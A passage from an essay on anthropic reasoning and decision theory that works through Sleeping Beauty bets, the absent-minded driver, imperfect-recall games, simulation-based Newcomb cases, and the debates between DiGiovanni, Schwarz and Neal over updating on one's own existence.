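Linking decisions carries its own risks for evidential agents. *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes bets that together guarantee a loss for both halfers and thirders if they treat their choices as evidence about decisions made on different but symmetric information.

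The halfer's success with EDT also depends on a narrow reference class. *How I think we should do anthropics* notes that SSA combined with an evidential-like theory can give the best decisions ex ante if the class contains only observers in the agent's own situation, but that no standard decision theory achieves this for a wider class. In the incubator case with one outsider in the corridor, an SSA reasoner who includes him in her reference class gives tails a probability of 4/7. She would then pay up to 57 pence for a tails coupon under CDT and about 73 pence under EDT, whereas the best limit is 67 pence when gains are added together.

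### The absent-minded driver

In the coupon problem, Beauty's choice on Monday has no effect on what she can do on Tuesday. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, study a case where an earlier choice determines whether there is a later one. A driver is heading home along a motorway with two exits that look the same to her. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to her, and the second leads home, worth 4. If she passes both, she spends the night at a motel, worth 1. When she reaches an exit, she can't remember whether she has already passed one.

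A driver who cannot randomize has to do the same thing at both exits, so she never gets home. Always leaving pays 0 and always continuing pays 1, so in the bar she plans to continue. When she comes to an exit, she thinks it is equally likely to be either one, because she expects to pass both. Leaving now therefore seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. She wants to change her plan, although she has learned nothing unexpected and her preferences are the same. But if she is a driver who leaves, she must be at the first exit, and should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein see this as a conflict between two reasonable principles. One is that an agent who has chosen the best plan needn't reconsider it unless her information or preferences change. The other is that she should always do what is best given her present beliefs.

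Allowing her to randomize improves the plan but keeps the conflict. If she continues with probability p at each exit, she gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². The plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²,

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it pays 4/3 on average. Tossing a coin at each exit would pay 1.25.

Suppose she follows this plan and arrives at an exit. She always reaches the first one, and she reaches the second two times in three. A thirder counts visits, so she gives the first exit a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6 and the second 0.4. If she follows CDT, she holds her choice at the other exit fixed at 2/3 and compares her two options:

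- Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.
- Continuing from the first exit leads to the motel with probability 2/3 and home with probability 1/3, which is worth 2. Continuing from the second is worth 1. Together they give 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

The options are equally good, so she has no reason to give up the plan. She would want to change any other plan, because leaving would look better if she expected to continue more often, and continuing would look better if she expected to continue less often.

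Now let her keep the credence of 0.6 but treat the two choices as linked, so that whatever p she picks now also applies at the other exit. If α is her credence that she is at the first exit, she expects

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

and her best p is (7α − 3)/6α, or zero if that is negative. With α = 0.6 this is 1/3. She thinks that moving from 2/3 to 1/3 raises her expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, yet a driver who always continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1. This is the thirder with EDT again. Reaching the second exit already counts extra in her credence, and she then credits the same journey with the new policy at both exits.

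She can't settle at 1/3 either, because a driver who continues that rarely is more likely to be at the first exit, so her α rises to 3/4 and her best p to 1/2. The only plan she wouldn't revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an average payoff of about 1.19. If she also lets α vary with each plan as she compares them, she settles at about 0.53 instead, with an average payoff of about 1.28. Both averages are below 4/3.

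Every journey includes at least one exit, so the halfer with EDT learns nothing from seeing one about how the journey as a whole will go. She compares policies by 4p − 3p², as she did in the bar, and keeps p = 2/3. She also keeps to her plan if she cannot randomize, because leaving at both exits is worth 0 to her, not 2.

A halfer with CDT departs from the best plan. Under that plan, a third of journeys end at the first exit. She splits her credence in the other two thirds evenly between the exits, so her credence that she is at the first is 2/3. Continuing is then worth 5/3 to her and leaving 4/3. She settles on continuing with a probability of about 0.74.

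| | Halfer | Thirder |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Continues with probability 0.74, averages 1.32 | Continues with probability 2/3, averages 1.33 |
| EDT | Continues with probability 2/3, averages 1.33 | Continues with probability 4/9, averages 1.19 |

The problem doesn't depend on the driver's failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading, from Isbell's 1957 work, in which the decision-maker is an organization whose agents share its aims and act separately on the same instructions. Identical copies fit that description well.

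### Why the combinations work, and where they get stuck

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that in every problem of this kind, as in the driver's case, a thirder who follows CDT does not want to depart from the best plan. Oesterheld and Conitzer extended the analysis in 2022. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) sets out their results, using general versions of both kinds of belief.

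Under *generalized thirding*, the agent's credence that she is at a given point is the expected number of times she reaches it under her plan, divided by the expected number of times she reaches any point that looks the same. Under *generalized double halving*, her credence in a complete course of events in which she faces the choice at least once is its ordinary probability divided by the probability that she faces the choice at all. A course in which she faces the choice several times gets no extra weight.

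A plan is stable if an agent who expects to follow it never wants to change it when she has to choose. Every plan that is best ex ante is stable for a halfer with EDT, and every plan that is stable for her is also stable for a thirder with CDT. The best plan is therefore always stable for a thirder with CDT.

The driver example shows why. Her plan is worth 4p − 3p², so if she raises p slightly, its value changes at the rate 4 − 6p. At an exit, a thirder with CDT values continuing at (4 − 6p)/(1 + p) more than leaving. Multiplying this by 1 + p, the number of exits she expects to reach, gives 4 − 6p again. Tewolde and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A small change in the policy alters each of the agent's choices a little, and for small enough changes the effects add up. She can work out each effect while holding the other choices fixed, and her credence weights it by how often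 she expects to face that choice. At the best plan, no small change helps, so no single deviation looks attractive.

The same argument explains what goes wrong in the other direction. A thirder with CDT detects only improvements that begin with a single changed choice, so she can get stuck at a bad plan. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, the agent first picks left, centre or right. Left gives her the same choice again, and she can't tell that she has already made it. If she picks right at either choice, or centre at the first, she then picks X or Y. She receives 5 for left, then right, then X, and 1 for right at the first choice, then Y. Everything else gives 0.

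Suppose she plans always to go centre and then to pick X. Picking Y instead would still pay nothing. She also gets nothing if she goes left just once, because she goes centre next, or if she goes right just once, because she then picks X. Her plan is therefore stable under CDT, although it pays 0. A halfer who uses EDT rejects it, because she can consider mixing left and right evenly *every* time she faces the choice. That yields left followed by right one time in four, for an average of 5/4, the highest possible.

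But a halfer with EDT can also get stuck. If she always goes right and picks Y, she receives 1. Neither changing how she picks a direction nor switching to X helps on its own. To reach 5/4 she would have to change both, but EDT as Tewolde and colleagues define it links only choices she can't tell apart.

So both combinations show that a believer in self-locating credences can follow the best plan, but neither guarantees that they will. An agent who chooses a whole policy at the start, as in UDT, avoids this problem. ADT has a version of it, since twins who are convinced that they will both defect will do so and confirm their own belief.

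### A copy in the predictor's head

These results all concern agents whose choices match because they are exact copies, or the same agent at different times. In Newcomb's problem, the other party is instead a predictor. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* whether an agent who follows causal decision theory can still reach the best policy by changing her beliefs about where or what she is.

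The idea comes from a reply to Newcomb's problem that several people have suggested. A highly accurate predictor may work by simulating the agent, in which case the agent can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put the million in the opaque box. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. On purely causal grounds, taking one box is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than taking both.

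The case of a less accurate predictor shows that the agent's credences must be a thirder's. This predictor tosses a coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the closed box. On tails, she simulates the agent and predicts the choice the simulation makes. Overall, she is right 75% of the time. The agent chooses once on heads and twice on tails, as in Sleeping Beauty. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, and a halfer assigns 1/4. With $1,000 in the open box, both take only the closed box.

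If the open box holds $400,000 instead, leaving it is still the better policy ex ante, averaging $750,000 against $650,000 for taking it. A causal thirder also leaves it, because a third of $1 million is more than two thirds of $400,000. A causal halfer takes both boxes, because a quarter of $1 million is less than three quarters of $400,000. The thirder switches at $500,000, the same amount at which the better policy changes.

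Cooper and colleagues then consider agents who merely reason alike. Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate in each decision with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

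No copy of Dorothea exists in this story, but the formula behaves as if there were some. It is what would result if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, took the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and did the opposite otherwise. Six simulations and one real Dorothea make seven, so as a thirder Dorothea gives herself only a 1/7 chance of being real. With these beliefs, three plans are stable under CDT:

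| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her average payoff | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Between the other two |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Worst of all possible plans |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Best of all possible plans |

The best and worst plans both pass the test, though the theorem only requires that the best one does. Her average payoff is at a minimum at 0.36, where a small change in either direction makes almost no difference. She also sees no reason to change if she always defects, because a single simulation that cooperated would be outvoted by the other two.

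Simulations can produce a relation between two agents' policies exactly only if its formula is a polynomial with no negative coefficients when written in terms of the probabilities of the acts. A formula with a square root doesn't meet this condition, so Cooper and colleagues also define "generalised generalised thirding", which needs no simulations. It weights the agent's credence in being a given person by how strongly a small change in her own policy would change that person's policy. They prove that the best policy is stable for a causal agent with these beliefs whenever the relation is differentiable. In their square-root version of the twins' case, Dorothea assigns a probability of 1/6 to being Dorothea, and cooperating comes out ahead by 1/6 of a unit.

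These numbers may not be beliefs any more. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation each time and ignored it, Dorothea's credence that she is real would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, although Theodora would otherwise behave the same way and the same plans would remain stable. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of credences would work. They also let an agent give some credence to being a person whose evidence differs from hers. Otherwise twins in differently coloured shoes would lose the benefit of their similarity, since each could see which twin she was. An agent who wanted to know where she is would hardly reason like this. The credences seem to be more of a bookkeeping device, and a planner could keep track of the same things without them.

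The equivalence fails if the other party's behaviour jumps. For example, a predictor might fill the closed box if the agent's probability of leaving the $1,000 is at least 1/2. The best policy is then to leave it exactly half the time, which guarantees the million and collects the $1,000 as often as possible. A causal agent will randomize only if both acts look equally good, so her credence in being real must make the possible loss of $1,000 balance whatever she might cause by influencing the prediction. If the open box holds $2,000 instead, the best policy is the same, but that credence no longer makes the two acts equally good, and a credence about where she is shouldn't depend on the size of a prize. Cooper and colleagues prove the stronger result that there is a problem with a jump in which no theory of self-locating belief makes the best policy stable under CDT, as long as the theory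 always gives some credence to being any exact copy that might exist, and none to being in a situation that cannot occur.

They also have to assume that linked agents randomize independently. If the driver's dice always showed the same number at both exits, mixing would never get her home, and her best plan would be to continue every time. A thirder with CDT would then want to exit, for the same reason as the driver without dice. A halfer with EDT would still continue, so her way of counting is more reliable in that case.

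### How hard the plans are to find

When a problem involves only two exits or a coupon, a little algebra finds the best plan. Larger problems are much harder. They arise in computer science when programs deliberately discard information. For example, some of the strongest poker programs discard unimportant parts of earlier play so that they can model the present in more detail.

When the player remembers everything, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the problem. When she forgets, her average payoff can be almost any polynomial in the probabilities of her choices, and such polynomials are hard to maximize. Deciding whether some plan achieves a given average payoff is NP-hard, so a fast general method for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast method. Tewolde and colleagues show that the problem remains NP-hard even if the player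 makes at most three choices and can never tell them apart.

Stable plans should be easier to find, because the agent only has to reach a point where she sees no improvement. She can start from any plan and keep making small changes that raise its value, a procedure that Tewolde and colleagues recommend for thirders with CDT. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare the difficulty of the three tasks for a single player:

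| What the agent looks for | To very high precision | To moderate precision |
|---|---|---|
| The best plan ex ante | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| A stable plan for a halfer with EDT | PLS-complete | Polynomial time |
| A stable plan for a thirder with CDT | CLS-complete | Polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems in which step-by-step improvement is sure to end somewhere, but may take extremely long. CLS is contained in PLS, so the thirder's task is the easiest of the three, in line with the chain of results above: she accepts more plans and so has less to rule out. (The polynomial time for the halfer assumes a fixed limit on the number of options at each choice.)

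This reduction in computation doesn't help an agent who wants a *good* plan. Deciding whether any stable plan reaches a given average is still NP-hard, both for thirders with CDT and for halfers with EDT. Self-locating beliefs let an agent check her plan one choice at a time, but to find a good one she still has to do the search that an updateless agent does.

With several players, there may be no set of policies in which each player's policy is best given the others'. In a penalty shoot-out from the 2024 paper, the striker picks a side before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first pick. She can score only if the two picks match. She and the goalkeeper must both be unpredictable, so each has to be equally likely to choose either side. But if she picks evenly at random both times, her picks often differ, and she would do better to choose one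 side for both. The goalkeeper can then exploit that choice, so no pair of strategies is best for both players.

If the striker instead makes each of her two decisions taking the other as given, mixing evenly is stable, because changing either decision alone doesn't improve the result. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's treatment of a forgetful player as several separate selves to games with any number of players, and prove that every finite game has at least one such equilibrium. The striker therefore always has a stable strategy if she doesn't choose for both moments at once, but here mixing evenly makes half of her kicks go wrong before the goalkeeper has moved.

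## Updating on one's existence and accepting the earlier loss

A thirder who follows EDT will pay up to £4/5 for a coupon worth only £2/3 as judged on Sunday. DiGiovanni (2024, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*) argues that she can keep both her credence and her decision theory, although the usual conclusion is that she should change one of them. On his account, she treats her existence and position as evidence about the world, and her choice as evidence about her copies' choices, then acts on the beliefs she has at that moment. If her policy looks bad from Sunday, he doesn't think this shows that she is making a mistake on Monday.

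### Three rules for updating

DiGiovanni compares SIA with the widest and narrowest forms of SSA. If L observers in a world share the agent's observation and N do not, the observation supports that world in proportion to L under SIA, and to L/(L + N) under the widest form of SSA. The narrowest form only rules out worlds where L is zero. Linked agents arrive at the same weights by combining scores, but DiGiovanni instead derives them from how probable the observation was. He counts moments of observation, so Beauty's two wakings on tails count separately. He says an agent "anthropically updates" if she uses SIA or the widest form of SSA, and he treats the narrowest form as hardly updating at all.

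He derives the first two rules from ordinary probability. The chance that the agent makes this observation in a world is the chance that she exists there, multiplied by the chance that, if she exists, she is one of the L observers who make it. If she is equally likely to be any observer, the second factor is L/(L + N). If she was certain to exist in any suitable world, the first factor is 1, which gives SSA. If her chance of existing was instead proportional to the number of observers, L + N, the product is proportional to L, which gives SIA.

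The weak step is the assumption that she is equally likely to be any observer. A defender of the narrow rule can reply that nobody drew her position by lot, and that she was always going to be the person she is. DiGiovanni grants this reply some merit. He prefers to think of "I" as a first-person perspective that could have been any observer's, but he claims only that this is plausible. A commenter on his post complained that he simply assumes it. That seems fair, although the narrow rule depends on an equally unsupported assumption about who she had to be.

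### What is credible and what pays

Many objections to this kind of updating assume that a rule for forming beliefs is worth having only if the agent does well by acting on it. DiGiovanni calls this view "pragmatism about anthropics" and replies that it makes beliefs depend on the wrong things.

Suppose two agents in the incubator both follow EDT and have the same evidence. One adds up all the copies' gains and needs a credence of 1/2 in tails to reach her best price of £2/3. The other is physically selfish, counting only her own coupon, and needs a credence of 2/3 to reach the same price. If beliefs had to produce the best policy, they would have to disagree about the coin because one is more generous than the other. An agent undecided between CDT and EDT would have to revise her view of the coin whenever she heard a good argument about decision theory. DiGiovanni finds this bizarre and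 says he knows of no other subject where beliefs should work this way.

Armstrong avoids the problem by assigning no self-locating credences. DiGiovanni instead treats beliefs as basic, so an agent first works out what she thinks the world is like and then acts on that view. He asks whether someone who faced only one decision in her life, and no Dutch books, would have no reason to believe one thing rather than another.

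He also argues that refusing to update does not guarantee a good policy. In a case he adapts from Joe Carlsmith, ten people close their eyes and God tosses a fair coin. God puts a red jacket on one of them at random if the coin lands heads, and on all ten if it lands tails. Each person in a red jacket may accept a deal. Suppose it pays her $5 on heads and costs her $1 on tails.

A woman who sees her red jacket and doesn't update still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she cares only about her own money, she expects to gain $2 and accepts the bet. But before the toss, she had a 1 in 20 chance of winning $5 and a 1 in 2 chance of losing $1, so a policy of accepting loses her 25 cents on average. If she updates, she gives tails a probability of 10/11, expects to lose about 45 cents, and refuses.

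Caring about the others helps the woman who doesn't update, but only if their choices are closely linked to hers. If each of the other nine has probability q of being linked, she counts 1 + 9q losses on tails, so she still accepts when q is below 4/9. She declined to update to avoid double-counting the jackets, but when the links are weak she undercounts them.

The commenter replied that a flaw in one theory doesn't justify adding a flaw to another. But DiGiovanni, who doesn't think beliefs should be judged by the policies they lead to, argues only that this test would not reliably favour the people who propose it.

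### The loss seen from Sunday

His main example is a pair of bets from Briggs. With one choice of stakes, Beauty wins or loses these amounts:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +$17 | −$14 |
| Waking bet, once on heads and twice on tails | −$19 | +$12 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to anybody who thinks the coin is fair. On waking, a thirder who uses EDT values the other bet at (1/3)(−$19) + (2/3)($12), or about $1.67. She accepts both and is certain to lose $2.

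DiGiovanni distinguishes two situations. In the first, Beauty can commit on Sunday, when she has nothing to update on yet and can see that taking both bets would lose money. She therefore commits to taking only the Sunday bet, and nobody can exploit her. This follows from EDT itself, since an agent following EDT chooses the best available act, and committing is available on Sunday.

In the other situation, she makes no commitment. She wakes, believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, and accepts the bet. DiGiovanni sees no error in this because, although the pair of bets is bad, she isn't choosing the pair. If the coin fell tails, the heads world that mattered equally on Sunday doesn't exist, and he sees no reason for her to decide as if she were still considering both. Similarly, he thinks an agent facing counterfactual mugging should commit to paying if she gets the chance beforehand,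 but should not pay if she is "born into" the problem.

The argument works best for agents in the incubator, who never had a Sunday. Beauty did have one, and she knew then what was coming. Refusing the Sunday bet would only have made things worse, since the waking bet alone loses $3.50 on average. On Sunday she wanted to stop herself from accepting on Monday, and she would have paid up to $3.50 to do so. She would also need a commitment she could not break. If she only resolves to refuse, she can still accept when she wakes, and her updated beliefs favour accepting.

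DiGiovanni cites a precedent in Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). Hedden holds that a person's relation to her earlier self is not importantly different from her relation to another person when we judge whether she is rational. Two strangers can each make a rational bet and still lose money between them. On Hedden's view, the same can be true of Sunday's Beauty and Monday's.

### A known pattern of loss

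The commenter still held that the correct betting odds are those that systematically lead to winning. Beauty would lose $2,000 over a thousand runs, and she can work this out before the first run.

If the runs follow one another and she remembers the earlier ones, she can commit on the Sunday of each run. But suppose a thousand incubators run at once, each with its own coin, and no agent can tell which one made her. All their purchases of the tails coupon are linked. At 75 pence, a thirder who follows EDT now expects the thousand runs together to lose about £125, so she refuses to buy. Her highest price falls from 80 pence to just under 67, which is the price that looks best beforehand.

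DiGiovanni doesn't make this calculation, but it supports his position. His agent accepts a bad price for a single run because the runs in which she would lose are merely possible. When those runs are real, she counts them and stops buying. The objection therefore has to be about losses in worlds that don't exist, and he denies that she should care about those.

Clifton and DiGiovanni's *Winning isn't enough* (2024) also argues that "winning" gives an agent very little guidance. Without further principles, they say, it either permits a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or replaces her own goals with some other objective. DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026) extends the point to choices spread over several situations, arguing that a bad pattern among them does not show what is wrong with any one preference. He says this would "arguably" undermine most Dutch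 book arguments, including those against people he disagrees with.

### Updateless from now on

Another commenter on the 2024 post challenged him with the case of an agent who expects her later self to act against her present wishes, but who does not want to fix a detailed plan now because she will be able to think better later. She seems to have reason to make herself updateless.

DiGiovanni agrees, on the condition that an agent becomes updateless with respect to the beliefs she has when she makes the change, including everything she has already learned from her own existence. The most a Beauty will pay for the coupon therefore depends on when she makes the change, so two Beauties can differ even if they are in otherwise identical situations and know the same facts about the experiment. One who makes the change on Sunday pays up to £2/3. One who makes it just after waking has already raised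 her credence in tails to 2/3, so she pays up to £4/5 and goes on doing so.

The commenter doubted that an agent could justify making the change at one moment rather than another. Suppose she makes it in middle age. She may then reflect that she would have made it at fifteen if she had known about updateless reasoning, and that only an accident prevented it. She could correct for the accident by acting as if she had made the change at fifteen. Nothing seems to stop her from repeating this for still earlier selves, until she is back at a prior that contains nothing she has learned.

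The commenter also found it odd that hardly anybody would update as DiGiovanni defends, since most future agents would descend from agents who had made the change. DiGiovanni replied that, unlike him, those agents have predecessors who bound them. As for the fifteen-year-old, he said that a hypothetical earlier self might call his present choice a mistake, but that it is not one from his current perspective. Another commenter objected to the binding itself, asking whether an adult would want her ten-year-old self to have had that power over her.

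### Keeping what earlier evidence supported

DiGiovanni lets an agent follow her present evidence when it conflicts with her view on Sunday. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues, by contrast, that she should sometimes keep a belief that her present evidence no longer supports. His claim is about how beliefs should change, not about choosing a policy in advance. He bases it on the conservative principle that an agent should not revise a belief on receiving information she had rationally regarded as irrelevant to it.

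In Schwarz's first case, a woman starts building an exact duplicate of her brain in a vat on Monday and activates it on Friday. From then on, she and the duplicate have the same experiences and apparent memories. If her evidence is only what they share, she can't tell from it which one she is, and proportioning her belief to it would mean a credence of 1/2 that she is the original. He thinks she should stay confident that she is the original. She knew on Monday that the duplicate would exist by Friday, and never thought that this would make her own past doubtful.

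She could foresee that becoming unsure would take her further from the truth. It would also cost her money if the machine copied her whole body. On Monday a bookmaker could sell her, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if she ever went to school, and on Saturday he could buy it back for 60 cents. Worse, if she feared that a lump in her neck was cancer, she could make herself about 99% confident that it was harmless by ordering a hundred copies of herself with harmless lumps.

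Schwarz's Fission Gamble case directly conflicts with DiGiovanni's rules. A coin has a 99% chance of heads. On heads, the experimenter puts a woman in one of a hundred rooms and fills the others with 99 copies of her friend Pedro. On tails, the rooms hold 99 copies of her and one Pedro. She wakes and finds that she isn't a Pedro. One person has this evidence on heads, and 99 have it on tails. Under SIA, or SSA with all hundred people in the reference class, heads therefore gets a weight of 0.99 × 1 and tails a weight of 0.01 × 99. These are equal, so her credence in heads falls from 0.99 to 0.5. Schwarz says she should keep it at 0.99, because she has learned nothing that she previously thought relevant to the coin.

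Schwarz's advice suits an agent who links her choices to those of her copies, although he doesn't draw the connection. Suppose each copy can buy a coupon that pays £1 on tails, and she adds up their gains. The highest price worth paying, judged beforehand, is 50 pence. She reaches that price if she keeps her credence in heads at 0.99 and counts 99 linked purchases on tails. If she lowers her credence to 0.5 and still counts all 99, she pays up to 99 pence. Schwarz is cautious about bets here because it isn't clear how to count her profits after tails.

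Schwarz argues against Hedden that a rule for changing beliefs applies to a process and doesn't require the later self to look up what she used to think. Someone who watches two apples go into an empty box and one come out should believe that one is left. That belief depends on her keeping the earlier information. Schwarz adds that a creature made of one-second pieces of different rational people would not be a rational agent, even if every piece were coherent.

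### Agents who lose track of their position

In a companion paper, *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* (2025), Schwarz applies this approach to Beauty. He accepts that her evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3, but holds that her credence should stay at 1/2. If she simply carried her Sunday beliefs forward, she would wake certain that it was Monday. If the coin landed tails, she would wake in the same state of mind on Tuesday and be wrong. She therefore has to allow for both days. Schwarz averages her accuracy over the two tails wakings and gets the same credences as the ordinary halfer.

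He concedes that a bookmaker can exploit this Beauty, since the threat to her memory forces her away from the ideal, but he constructs a Dutch book against thirders too. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins $8 on heads and loses $7 on tails. Each time she wakes, she can say "deal". This costs her $9 on heads, and on tails it earns her a single payment of $6 if she says it both times. A thirder who follows EDT expects to gain $1 by saying it, so she does, and she loses $1 overall however the coin lands. Milano's *Bayesian Beauty* maintains that thirders are not open to such books when the problem is set up correctly. Ackermans's *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers* (2026) argues that Schwarz's defence of halfing fails. It describes a Beauty who dreams, and whose credence in heads drops below 1/2 once she learns that someone has woken her.

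Schwarz does not argue this himself, but one can infer from his principle that conservatism gives a newly made agent in the incubator no reason to stay at 1/2, because she has no earlier belief to keep. She would have to start from her evidence, and the dispute over the three rules would begin again.

We can also infer that, in the duplicate-brain case, the woman and her duplicate will name the same probability for "I am the original". Their squared errors total 1 if both name 1 (0 for her and 1 for the duplicate), but only 0.5 if both name 1/2 (0.25 each). Keeping her old confidence is therefore best for her own accuracy but not for the pair's. Schwarz's advice in both this case and Sleeping Beauty depends on whose errors count. He counts Beauty's Tuesday error because both wakings inherit her Sunday beliefs, and he leaves out the duplicate's error because the duplicate isn't a continuation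 of the woman. He admits that this last point is not obvious.

### What would move either side

Another Dutch book is unlikely to persuade DiGiovanni, who already accepts that Beauty loses if she has made no commitment. A critic would have to find a fault in Beauty's reasoning on Monday without relying on her point of view on Sunday. The critic could question the assumption that she is equally likely to be any observer. Schwarz's argument could also help, but only if he can show that Beauty on Sunday and Beauty on Monday form a single thinker in a way that two strangers do not. He says he has little hope of persuading anyone committed to judging beliefs by present evidence alone.

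DiGiovanni would have to give the updateless side a reason to treat a commitment Beauty made on Sunday differently from one she would have made if offered the chance. His answer is that only a real commitment removes an option. That explains why she can take the waking bet if she made no commitment, but someone who thinks she should follow a good plan even when nothing enforces it will still ask why she should take the bet.

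## Which agents are linked

Whether Beauty keeps to Sunday's plan or acts on Monday's evidence, she has to know which agents' answers are linked to her own. This is easy for exact copies in identical rooms. It is harder for most other agents, who have different memories, know different facts or think slightly differently. The natural reference class in *Anthropics and Fermi* is all linked estimates. An averager can use it to decide whom to count only if there is a fact about which estimates are linked.

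Two agents may be linked because they have the same evidence and must therefore name the same number. They may also be linked because they apply the same rule to different evidence, so choosing the rule settles both answers, even if the answers differ. Armstrong's comparison with identical copies in a Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that he means agents who name the same number. But an agent who follows UDT chooses a whole policy, which links everyone who uses it, whatever they have seen.

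### One number or one rule

The two readings give different results in an invented case, loosely modelled on one where Armstrong puts people in numbered rooms. Two worlds are equally likely, one with 10 people and the other with 1,000. All of these people reason in the same way, and each knows her birth rank, meaning her place in her world's order of birth. Each world contains exactly one person of rank 5, who has to estimate the probability that she lives in the large world.

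If she averages only over people with the same evidence as her, she is the only person in the average in each world. Each world therefore keeps its weight of 1/2, and her best estimate is 1/2.

If she averages over everybody who shares her rule, she must count the numbers the rule assigns to every rank. The number for rank 5 accounts for one score in ten in the small world and one in a thousand in the large world. The weights are therefore 1/2 × 1/10 for the small world and 1/2 × 1/1,000 for the large world, a ratio of 100 to 1. Her best estimate of the large world's probability is 1/101.

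This rule is the best one for somebody who wants a low average penalty. Anyone of rank 11 or above knows that the world is large and says 1. If ranks 1 to 10 all say 1/101, the average penalty is about 0.0001 in the small world and 0.0098 in the large one, where the other 990 people are exactly right. If they all say 1/2, the penalties are 0.25 and 0.0025. Averaged over the two worlds, the penalty is about 0.005 if they say 1/101 and 0.126 if they say 1/2.

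The answers for the large world, before and after people learn their ranks, are:

| How the agent combines the scores | Nobody knows her rank | She knows that her rank is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds them | 100/101 | 1/2 |
| Averages over everybody who shares her rule | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Averages over people with the same evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 |

An agent who adds the scores doesn't need to know which reading is right. The other ranks' penalties don't depend on the number for rank 5, so she can choose each number separately. But for an agent who averages them, people who share her rule dilute her score just as outsiders would. Her odds under Armstrong's natural class are therefore either even or 100 to 1, depending on what "linked" means.

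Both worlds were bound to contain someone of rank 5, so even odds may seem the obvious answer. But this agent's evidence is unusually simple. Real people also know details such as what they had for breakfast, and each such detail shrinks the class of people with exactly the same evidence.

### People with exactly one's own evidence

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), a rule of belief under which an agent conditions on the fact that *somebody* exists with all of her memories. She ignores the indexical information that she is that person. Neal offers FNC as a replacement for both SSA and SIA, which he considers ad hoc. FNC needs no reference class.

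In one of Neal's examples, an experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, and the subjects think each number equally likely. Each subject goes alone into a room, tosses a coin three times and writes down the result. One of them gets heads, tails, tails and wonders how many subjects there are. If she conditions only on somebody having written down that sequence, the probability of a single subject falls from 0.05 to about 0.009, and the probability of 20 subjects rises from 0.05 to 0.069. Neal thinks this is wrong, because she was bound to get some sequence and it shouldn't matter which.

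Under FNC, she conditions on there being someone who got that sequence and shares her hair colour, schooling, taste in music and opinion of rice pudding. Any one subject has only a tiny chance of matching all this. With n subjects, the chance that one of them matches is almost exactly n times as great, so the probability that there are n subjects becomes n/210. This ranges from about 0.005 for one subject to 0.095 for 20, and the coin tosses don't affect it. SIA gives the same answer.

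Neal shows that the agreement is general as long as exact duplicates are unlikely. When they are likely, FNC gives different answers. As Armstrong puts it, FNC amounts to SSA with a reference class of people who share all the agent's experiences, so it produces the drifting estimate in his case of the dust on the wall, with one person on heads and 99 on tails. To see how fast the estimate drifts, suppose that each person sees one of m equally likely patterns. On heads, the chance that somebody sees the agent's pattern is 1/m. On tails it is 1 − (1 − 1/m)⁹⁹. Her estimate for heads moves as follows:

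| Possible patterns | Chance that somebody on tails sees hers | Her estimate for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | Almost 1 | 1/3 |
| 10 | Almost 1 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.094 | 0.0105 |

Her estimate of the chance of heads moves from the halfer's 1/2 towards SIA's 1/100. Even with only two possible patterns, seeing either one lowers it to 1/3. Before looking at the wall, she would pay 50 pence for a ticket that pays £1 on heads. Afterwards, she would sell it for 34 pence.

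In a separate post, Armstrong calls this an inconsistency over time, because the probability she expects to hold later differs from her current one. *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* finds the same fault in SIA, and a different one in SSA, under which an agent's decisions can change the probability of past events. The inconsistency is therefore not unique to FNC, but an SIA reasoner's estimate shifts once, when she finds herself among the possible copies, while under FNC the estimate can shift whenever the copies notice something trivial.

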